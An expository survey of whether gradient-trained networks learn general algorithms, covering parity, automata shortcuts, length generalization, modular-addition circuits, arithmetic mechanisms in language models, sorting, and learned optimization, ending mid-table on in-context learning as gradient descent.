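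An ordinary algorithm needs hardly more than 40 examples. Suppose 110 and 011 are labeled odd and 111 is labeled even. The strings 110 and 111 differ only in the third bit and have different labels, so the third bit counts. Comparing 011 with 111 shows that the first bit counts too. If the second bit also counted, 110 would be even, so it doesn't count. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, does this for any number of bits. So there is a short, fast program for learning parity that a universal substrate can run, but gradient descent on the examples doesn't find it.

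### Functions that depend on every bit

Transformers have trouble with parity even when every bit counts and they don't have to learn which ones matter. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this to the function's sensitivity, the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For strings of 100 bits, sensitivity is 1 for the value of the first bit, about 8 for majority, and 100 for parity.

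When attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit typically moves the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, later layers have to magnify this difference until it reverses the output. They can use large weights or layer normalization, which magnifies values strongly when their spread is small. But this also magnifies the effect of small errors in the network's weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer computes parity on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to its weights will on average change its answers substantially.

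The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated and take up very little of the weight space, which helps explain why random transformers compute functions of low sensitivity. Length generalization is also fragile. Even if some weight setting is correct at every length, a network whose training ends slightly away from it will fail on long enough inputs.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, the loss around networks trained to compute parity became steeper as the strings got longer. For less sensitive functions, the loss was orders of magnitude flatter and hardly changed with length. At 25 bits, the parity loss fell to zero just as the steepness jumped. These figures include only the runs that succeeded.

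The difficulty disappears when the model writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new entry depends on only one bit and the previous entry, so its sensitivity stays low. Hahn and Rofin found little increase in steepness for such models even at about 300 bits. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs, but not the path that training takes. Still, it gives a good reason why a function can be easy to express but hard to learn in the same architecture.

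### Shortcuts

Parity is one of many tasks that a finite automaton can solve by reading symbols one at a time and updating its state. This takes one sequential step per symbol, far more steps than a transformer has layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied what transformers learn instead.

Suppose each symbol tells someone how to rearrange three cups, one of which hides a ball. To find the ball after eight rearrangements, one can combine the first and second into a single rearrangement, the third and fourth into another, and so on, rather than follow the ball through each in turn. Combining the results in the same way leaves one rearrangement after three rounds, so the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of symbols. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way,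 and that a large class of automata requires only a fixed number of layers.

They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using 100-symbol strings labeled with the correct state after every symbol. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs got over 99% of the states right on new strings of the same kind. Memorization can't explain this, since training covered at most a million of the roughly $10^{30}$ or more possible strings. Parity was probably much easier to learn with labels at every position than with a single label at the end, because the first few positions supply short cases to start from. Training was still unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

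The solutions failed on other kinds of strings. A transformer can compute parity by adding up the 1s with attention and then using a small feedforward network to look up whether the total is odd. Random strings of 100 bits almost always contain between 30 and 70 ones, so a total such as 90 almost never appears in training. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy dropped, and the errors occurred at totals that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. These results fit the counting shortcut, although Liu and colleagues didn't examine the networks' internals to confirm it.

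LSTMs, a common recurrent design, stayed perfectly accurate in the same tests, as did transformers that wrote out each state and had a built-in preference for recent text. All these networks can express parity at the tested lengths, so expressive power can't explain why only some learned a procedure that kept working. The difference comes from which solutions each design makes easy for training to reach. A recurrent network applies one update rule at every step, as the general procedure does.

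### What a learner can extend to longer chains of thought

To use a chain of thought on longer problems, a transformer has to continue it correctly beyond the length of any example it has seen. Kraus and colleagues studied when this is possible for an idealized learner that doesn't work like gradient descent. For each length n, the learner sees every correct trace of up to n symbols and selects a transformer that reproduces them all. It considers only transformers with limited precision whose attention depends on the relative distance between positions up to some maximum, and it prefers simpler ones. A task is learnable if, once n is large enough, the selected transformer is also correct up to a longer test length set in advance.

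Earlier work had shown that such a learner succeeds on any task that can be written in C-RASP, a small language whose programs mostly count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the totals. Kraus and colleagues proved that with a fixed set of symbols, a C-RASP program can't solve any problem outside TC0, even if it writes a chain of thought. TC0 is also the class that limits what a single pass can compute. For a problem outside TC0, one can choose test lengths at which the learner keeps failing, no matter how long the training traces become.

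The trouble comes from copying text that contains repeated passages and from finding the latest of several entries about the same tape cell. The Turing machine format of Kraus and colleagues avoids both operations by labeling cells and recording changes. With this format, the idealized learner can learn to run any Turing machine, using traces proportional in length to the machine's running time. Longer tapes need more labels, so training starts the numbering at random points to prepare the model for labels beyond the training lengths.

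Recording changes also helps with parity. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more entry than there are 1s. The last entry, "odd", is the answer. At each step the model only has to compare the number of entries with the number of 1s, which C-RASP can express.

Kraus and colleagues tested this with transformers of 25 million weights, trained on inputs of up to 30 or 50 symbols. They compared formats on inputs up to twice as long and reported the best three runs for each:

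- On parity, the alternating format worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed.
- On nested true-or-false formulas, labels improved the results markedly.
- When the model had to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, labels extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length. Recording changes as well improved it further.

Labels also helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, when the prompt included examples that used labels. The labels helped more on longer problems. The theory's predictions about formats thus seem to hold for gradient descent, at least over modest increases in length.

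In both the theorem and these training experiments, the examples show every step of the algorithm in a format chosen to suit the network. The network still has to infer the rules behind the steps and keep applying them. So this positive result is about learning a demonstrated procedure, which is much easier than discovering one from questions and answers alone.

### Finding a program by random search

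A network can sometimes discover an algorithm from labeled examples alone. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Kakade and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that provably learns as well as any efficient learning algorithm that a fixed-size Turing machine can run. One such algorithm is Gaussian elimination, so the network can learn parity.

The network arranges its internal values in a grid, and every layer applies the same small filter to each 3 × 3 patch. A Turing machine changes only the area around its head at each step, so a suitable filter can encode the machine's rules, with each layer performing one step. The number of weights in the filter depends only on the number of states in the machine, not on the size of the network. A separate layer stores the training examples.

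The procedure finds the program by drawing the filter's weights at random from a small fixed set of values, so each draw has some chance of producing the right rules. It trains the network after each draw, repeats this many times, and keeps the version that does best on a separate set of examples. Gradient descent only copies the training data into the storage layer and does not change the filter's weights.

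This is the best theoretical support for the argument from universality, because expressive power and random weights together produce a general algorithm. But the number of draws this could take rises extremely fast with the size of the program. For a machine with s states, the guaranteed chance of success per draw is $s^{-cs^2}$, where c is a constant. If c were 1, a machine with ten states could take about $10^{100}$ draws. Goel and colleagues say that their constants are far too large for practical use.

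The architecture included a tape, a loop, and a set of weight values known to be sufficient. Because the data contained only inputs and labels, the program came from the search. The program was still selected, since the procedure kept it for doing well on the task. If every layer had its own weights, as in an ordinary feedforward network, the chance of drawing the algorithm would shrink exponentially as the dataset grew.

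### Training on the steps of an algorithm

In other positive results, gradient descent learns the rules but gets much more information about them. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that infinitely wide two-layer networks can exactly learn binary addition, binary multiplication and an instruction much like SUBLEQ's, with high probability if one averages enough trained networks. That instruction is enough to write any program.

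The network needs only 40 training examples to learn to add two ten-bit numbers, although there are over a million possible pairs, because each example is a rule for a few bits, such as what to do with two 1s in the same column. People wrote these rules and encoded them so that they wouldn't interfere with one another. A loop outside the network runs it repeatedly and rounds the result each time. The training data therefore contains the complete algorithm in pieces, and the network learns to recognize which pieces apply.

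In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on problems worked out in written steps. At each step, the model copies the previous line with a few changes, as a Turing machine changes only a small part of its tape. To add 4324 and 139, the model first adds 4 and 9, writes 3, carries 1, and marks the 4 and 9 as used. On the next line, it adds 2, 3 and the carried 1, and writes 6 in front of the 3.

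The model had 150 million weights. Some of its attention operations covered only the nearest few tokens, while others covered all tokens but had no information about position. This combination is known to help with copying. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy.

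Hou and colleagues also generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and trained a transformer on each. The transformers predicted a single step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but running a machine correctly requires getting every step right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, a run of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of having no errors. The proof that transformers can carry out such programs excludes tapes with repeated sequences of a certain length, and Kraus and colleagues point out that this rules out full universality.

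Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) object in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* that this training data reveals the machine's changes of state, so the transformer only has to memorize an algorithm it has been given. They seem right that the rules came from the data, but applying those rules correctly to longer tapes is still an achievement for a transformer.

### Learning an interpreter from its actions

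In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), the same three researchers trained a small recurrent network, called a controller, to move around an unlimited grid. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. It learns from recordings of every symbol a hand-designed expert read or wrote and every move the expert made. The recordings leave out the expert's internal state, so the controller has to infer it.

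In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, however many examples it sees. Recording actions as well makes identification possible in principle, though not necessarily efficient.

The best controllers continued far beyond their training lengths without an error, up to the limit of the tests:

| Task | Recordings | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested |
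|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers took up to 50 million consecutive correct actions. Success depended on the training schedule, but other recurrent designs did equally well on the binary tasks.

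Papazov and colleagues also trained a controller to be a universal interpreter, which reads a Turing machine's description from the grid and runs the machine. The controller had 4,335 weights and learned from 75 recordings of five machines running on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran those machines and five new ones correctly on inputs of 500 symbols. The researchers extracted explicit lists of rules from trained controllers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that these lists simulate every Turing machine with binary symbols on every binary input. Extending the proofs to the networks themselves requires assuming that the networks' internal values stay close to the extracted states, which the tests support.

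Gradient descent can therefore find a universal program, and with surprisingly little data. But the researchers deliberately trained for universality by supplying the grid, the head and every visible action of a universal interpreter. Gradient descent learned to keep track of the information that the visible actions didn't show. For the interpreter, this meant finding a substitute for the expert's 15 internal states.

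The recordings did not fully determine that bookkeeping. Papazov and colleagues built false controllers that match the expert on every training-length input but stop too early on longer ones. For binary addition, the false controller needs 14 states, while the expert has 11. Some of the trained networks were large enough to represent the false version, yet most of them learned rules that passed the long tests. Gradient descent was evidently biased towards the general solution. A preference for simple solutions could explain this, since the false controllers need more states, but the researchers leave the cause open.

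### A rule with a missing entry

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, the expert's recordings include every kind of action the controller needs. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, instead removed part of the rule from the labels. The model had to predict a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s. This is parity again, so the rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray hid one entry by ignoring the model's prediction wherever that entry's pattern occurred.

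Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which should produce a 1. The three patterns that differ from it by one bit, 110, 101 and 011, all produce a 0, so a method that relies on the most similar cases gives the wrong answer. Gray proved this for several standard methods of that kind.

The model had two layers and predicted four successive steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. If it wrongly predicts a 0 for 111, the error changes the next row and reverses its predictions for that cell and both neighbors one step later. Some of those predictions count towards the loss, so training can correct the hidden entry indirectly. A separate calculation showed that the entry can be determined from two steps of data but not from one.

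With 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing entry. Gray then trained for 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In another rule, 8 of the 32 entries were hidden. All ten runs succeeded when the model passed its probabilities from step to step, but only one did when it rounded the probabilities to 0 or 1, and none did when it predicted a single step.

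So transformers can learn a rule's missing entry, which is "never seen" only in the sense that no label gives it directly. But the training procedure built in the repeated application of one rule, and the visible data determined the missing entry. The loss also penalized every wrong guess about that entry, though only later in the sequence. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for computation that the task doesn't reward.

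### What universality predicts about learning

A network can learn a procedure only if some setting of its weights can run it. Universality therefore helps identify which procedures can't be ruled out before training. It doesn't determine whether gradient descent will find them, which depends on other factors, such as whether partial solutions lower the loss and whether the data reveal intermediate steps.

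Greater expressive power can even make learning harder to guarantee, because more wrong programs fit the data. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that sees the correct label for every string up to length N and can search all C-RASP programs up to a size limit known to include the right one. The paper proves that no algorithm can calculate from the size limit how large N must be to guarantee the right answer at every length. This holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers.

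The proof uses programs that accept a string only if it encodes a whole-number solution to a particular equation. Such a program gives the same answers as one that rejects every string, until the strings are long enough to encode a solution. The first solution may be very large, or there may be none, and no algorithm can decide for every equation whether one exists. With fixed-precision arithmetic, there is a limit on how long strings must be to tell two programs apart, but that length may be exponential in the size of the program.

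The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. Training makes some procedures far more likely than they are under random weights, including a universal interpreter when the data demonstrate one. It also fails to find short, useful programs such as Gaussian elimination, even when the network could run them. Knowing that a network is universal isn't enough to predict whether training will find a given procedure.

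## What has been found inside networks trained on exact tasks

When training finds a procedure that works, researchers can sometimes recover it from the weights. This is easiest when every input has one correct answer, because a proposed algorithm then makes exact predictions. The most closely studied task of this kind is modular addition, or clock arithmetic.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is k × a/113 full turns from the starting point, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. With k = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°,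 which is the same position as 38.2°. That is the position of 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It can get the same result by multiplying and adding the stored values:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

The attention and feedforward layers compute these combinations. The output weights then use a similar identity to compare the result with the position of every possible answer c. Apart from a different weight for each frequency, the score for c is

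$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, and every cosine equals 1. The network used five frequencies, which give these scores for 60 + 70:

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
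| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 25 is almost indistinguishable from 17, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to nearly one full turn. On the other circles, different numbers nearly coincide, so only the correct answer gets a full score on all of them.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. In the feedforward layer, the sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in activation space. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them and keeping everything else made the network perform worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

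### Why the network stopped memorizing

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for traces of it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training pairs without them. The network memorized its training pairs for the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric circuit then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, although the loss on new pairs hardly moved. That loss dropped suddenly only after this gradual growth, when the memorized answers faded.

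The memorized solution already had almost no training loss, so the loss gave the network little reason to abandon it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch mainly to weight decay, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights. The sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit formed and fell faster as the memorized answers disappeared. With weaker weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other form of regularization it didn't happen in these networks. (Thilak and colleagues have argued that a quirk of the optimizer can play the same role.)

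The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarizes Varma and colleagues' account of grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights with every added example, while the general one doesn't, so with few enough examples, memorizing should require smaller weights. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if training continued on a small enough dataset, and their experiments confirmed this.

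So the switch from a list to a procedure does happen in practice. The network learned to use trigonometry from training data that contained only questions and answers. But its procedure is much less general than the addition children learn. It handles every pair of numbers from 0 to 112, using a separate learned position on the circles for each number, so it can't handle larger numbers or a different modulus.

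### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seem to solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the Clock. They found a different procedure, the Pizza, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed so it couldn't vary with the input.

The Pizza method adds two numbers using the point halfway between them on a circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies toward 12:30, or 0.5, and doubling 0.5 gives the sum, 1. For 8 and 5, the halfway point lies in the opposite direction, toward 6:30, and doubling 6.5 gives 13, which is also 1 on a clock. The halfway points for all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the center, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza. This method doesn't require multiplying the two inputs, which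 makes it easier for a network without adjustable attention.

The Pizza algorithm can't distinguish between the sums of different pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle. On a clock, the halfway point between 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A network using this algorithm should therefore produce lower scores for pairs that are nearly opposite, and Zhong and colleagues found this pattern. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

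As Zhong and colleagues gradually let attention vary with the input, networks switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Many networks used neither, and some seemed to combine the two.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would leave a set of evenly spaced candidates.

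A frequency in the network narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the table above, frequency 14 gives high scores to 17 and to the numbers eight steps away, 9 and 25. Another frequency gives high scores to a different set, and the correct answer is the number the two sets share. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give the correct answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score with a probability of at least one half. Twelve are enough for a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

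Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one of each type, and found nearly the same flat disc of halfway points in both. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks.

The two accounts differ about the middle of the computation. Both start with numbers on circles and end with cosine scores, and the deletions by Nanda and colleagues mostly tested the end. Whether there is one algorithm or several depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues' description covers more networks but is less useful for predicting how a particular network combines its two inputs.

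### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and the results are harder to interpret. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 6 to 70 billion weights on short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number and the answer is a single token. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for most of its performance.

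Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a certain number. None of these rules gives the answer by itself, but together they usually make the correct number score highest. The researchers concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm.

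Deleting the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, enough rules still applied, but they supported the correct answer slightly less. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually and accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at every stage the researchers examined, so there was no sign of one method replacing another, as happens in grokking.

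In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models of similar size, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found a method much closer to the Clock. The models represent a number partly by its place on a line and partly by its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, attention copies both numbers to the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 then build the same kind of representation for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

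Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model used this structure by replacing its activations for a number with the values their formula predicted. This restored the correct answer almost as well as inserting the original activations. A formula fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use at once.

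These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even sums both follows a simple rule and detects a position on the circle with period 2. A neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 could get that range from the line and the larger circles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The remaining disagreement is whether the parts work together as one procedure.

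For addition, later evidence suggests that they do. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around the circle on which it represents the months. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, in groups that each handle a different period. The same neurons add ordinary numbers, days of the week and hours.

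Swapping activations between tasks confirmed this. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to unrelated questions about months. Conversely, activations from the question about August made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. These two numbers have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100, so one would expect this mistake from this kind of representation. When the model gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

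This procedure is more general than the modular addition circuit, since the model uses it for several kinds of question, but it still has narrow limits. Llama answered only 82% of the month questions correctly within a single cycle, and Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do modular arithmetic when asked directly.

How numbers are split into tokens also affects what a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained only on addition developed circles when long numbers were split into several tokens, which made each token of the answer a sum modulo 1,000. When each number was a single token, whether circles appeared depended on the optimizer.

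### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. Every network learned to do this almost perfectly, but they fell into two distinct groups that could not be told apart by their loss. In one group, deleting the second attention operation made no difference. In the other, it reduced the share of lists sorted correctly to about zero. Only the networks that used both attention operations had learned a general procedure, which could sort much longer lists.

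To sort a list, a network has to find the next larger number at each step. If a list contains 16 of the numbers from 1 to 256, neighbors in the sorted list are about 15 apart on average, but if it contains 128, they are about 2 apart. The one-stage networks couldn't reliably separate numbers that were very close together. They even failed on short lists of consecutive numbers, which almost never occurred in training.

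In the two-stage networks, the role of each attention operation depended on how far away the next number was. When it was very close, the first operation could usually find it alone. When it was farther away, the second was mostly responsible for finding it. At intermediate distances, the first seemed to give the second a rough upper limit, leaving it fewer numbers to choose from. At typical distances, the second attended to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

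The random initial weights determined which method a network learned. When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26% of 100 networks became two-stage sorters. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's initial weights 20% larger lowered it to zero.

When finding the smallest number in a list, the one-stage networks did better on longer lists than the two-stage ones, despite using less of the network. The two-stage networks did worse when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer.

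This result comes closest to showing generality that nothing selected for. The loss rewarded sorting 16 numbers, and both methods did that. One method could also sort longer lists as a side effect, and which networks learned it depended on chance. But the networks did not gain a new kind of computation this way. The design also helped, because Gatmiry and colleagues left out the usual information about each number's position in the list, and including it would have prevented the networks from handling longer lists.

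### Changing states and planetary orbits

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, also found two methods for one task. They trained language models, some from scratch and some already trained on text, to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. Some models used the shortcut that Liu and colleagues described, which combines neighboring rearrangements in rounds.

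Other models first computed whether the rearrangement required an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. They then used the combining method to choose among the remaining orders. Models that used only the combining method tended to learn faster and generalize better. Li, Guo and Andreas could steer models toward either method by first training them on a related task.

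Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the rule that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses and the distance. The model did poorly. When the researchers used a program to find a formula that matched its predictions, the formula was not Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

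The same researchers reached a similar conclusion about models trained on the board game Othello. When these models learned a new task, they tended to treat different boards as similar if the boards allowed the same legal next moves. That information was enough to predict legal moves, which was what their training had rewarded.

The orbit experiment is weaker evidence about the network's internal steps than the deletions in modular addition, because it only tested how the model adapted to a new task. A model could contain an equivalent of Newton's law and still fail to use it after a little further training. But a simpler explanation is that the model never needed to compute forces, because orbits are regular enough to predict the next position from earlier ones, as astronomers did before Newton.

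### How representative the clean cases are

Researchers usually choose tasks for which they expect to find an algorithm, and networks small enough to examine completely. Modular addition, for example, has a finite table of inputs and well-understood mathematics. Gatmiry and colleagues used one attention operation per layer to make their networks easier to analyze. In their early tests, adding position information led to more complicated algorithms that were hard to interpret. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its feedforward layers have a simpler design than Llama's, even though Llama was much better at addition.

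Even for modular addition, the clean results come from a selected group of networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their standard for circular representations. Among those with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. Because the standard required an almost perfect match to pure waves, some of the other networks may have used less tidy circles. McCracken and colleagues' broader description might cover many of these. But Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arranged numbers along lines and more complicated curves, and they left most of those networks unexplained.

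Published successes therefore show what training can produce, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Researchers could also undercount algorithms, since one that nobody recognizes looks like a mess. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models would have looked less like an algorithm to someone who didn't know about the circles.

### Generality and leftover computation

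In these cases, the recovered procedures generalized as far as the training data and the network's design supported. Some worked on every possible input to a small problem, and one worked on several kinds of question. Generalizing to longer inputs was much harder, and only some of the sorting networks did it. None of the procedures came close to being a universal interpreter.

Every mechanism these researchers identified was related to the task. The best candidates for useless computation are leftovers. The embeddings in Nanda and colleagues' network had a sixth frequency that later layers barely used. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three extra circles suited to the number pairs that its three main circles handled badly. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra circles alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles were useful early in training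 and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. Some arithmetic neurons in Pythia also mattered less as training continued.

Like the swap test, these methods would probably have missed a computation that never affects the answer. The modular addition network had little room for such a computation, because a simple formula in a single frequency closely matched the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the feedforward layer, and weight decay kept shrinking weights that didn't help. In the language models, researchers explained only the small fraction of neurons that mattered for arithmetic, so their results are almost no evidence about what the rest of the network computes.

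## General procedures that training produces without asking for them

Researchers deliberately trained networks to add and sort. A network that had learned how to learn or plan would support the argument from universality more strongly, because these procedures apply to problems that nobody had in mind during training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes one example, optimizers, which are networks that search for good outputs. Whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal steps, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

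### When an internal search pays for itself

Training can find good actions in advance by tuning many rules of thumb, or the trained network can find them by searching as it runs.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a toy model. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

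$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose that P is 1,000,000 and that a search worth 20 bits costs 100,000:

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation, rules of thumb only | Bits per situation, with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 29 |

With these numbers, the search is worthwhile only above 5,000 kinds of situation. The common objection that specialized heuristics need fewer resources is therefore correct for narrow environments such as tic-tac-toe, which needs only a few rules. Hubinger and colleagues thought the objection applied to many systems of their time, but they expected internal search to be useful in games like chess and Go, where most positions are new. The model's assumptions are crude, since real situations have a lot in common, so it shows that variety favors search but doesn't give a reliable threshold.

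They also argue that compression can favor general procedures. A program that solves any maze may be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze, so a training process that favors short descriptions might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. But a penalty on running time works against general solvers, and Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a task is never an optimizer. Since circuit size is the relevant measure for a single pass, the compression argument is weaker for ordinary transformers than for networks that loop or write out their steps.

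A forum post, *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, goes much further and concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be an optimizer. It argues that separate heuristics for a thousand games would take up more memory than a single ability to win under any rules. The post describes itself as speculative, and one of its examples suggests a limit. Researchers examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They found features for coins, enemies and saws, whose positions changed from level to level, but nothing interpretable about the game's rules, which never changed. The post concludes that the agent learned only what helped it finish levels. If so, a network that is able to run a general planner won't learn one unless its training problems have varied rules.

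### Gradient descent inside attention

The best-studied learning procedure that models acquire through training is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations can translate the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3 could do this in 2020, although its developers had not designed its training to produce this ability.

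von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do the learning. Suppose the prompt contains three examples of a hidden rule, y = 2a − b, and asks for y when (a, b) is (1, 3). The correct answer is −1.

| Example (a, b) | Its label y | Dot product with (1, 3) | Label × dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
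| (0, 1) | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

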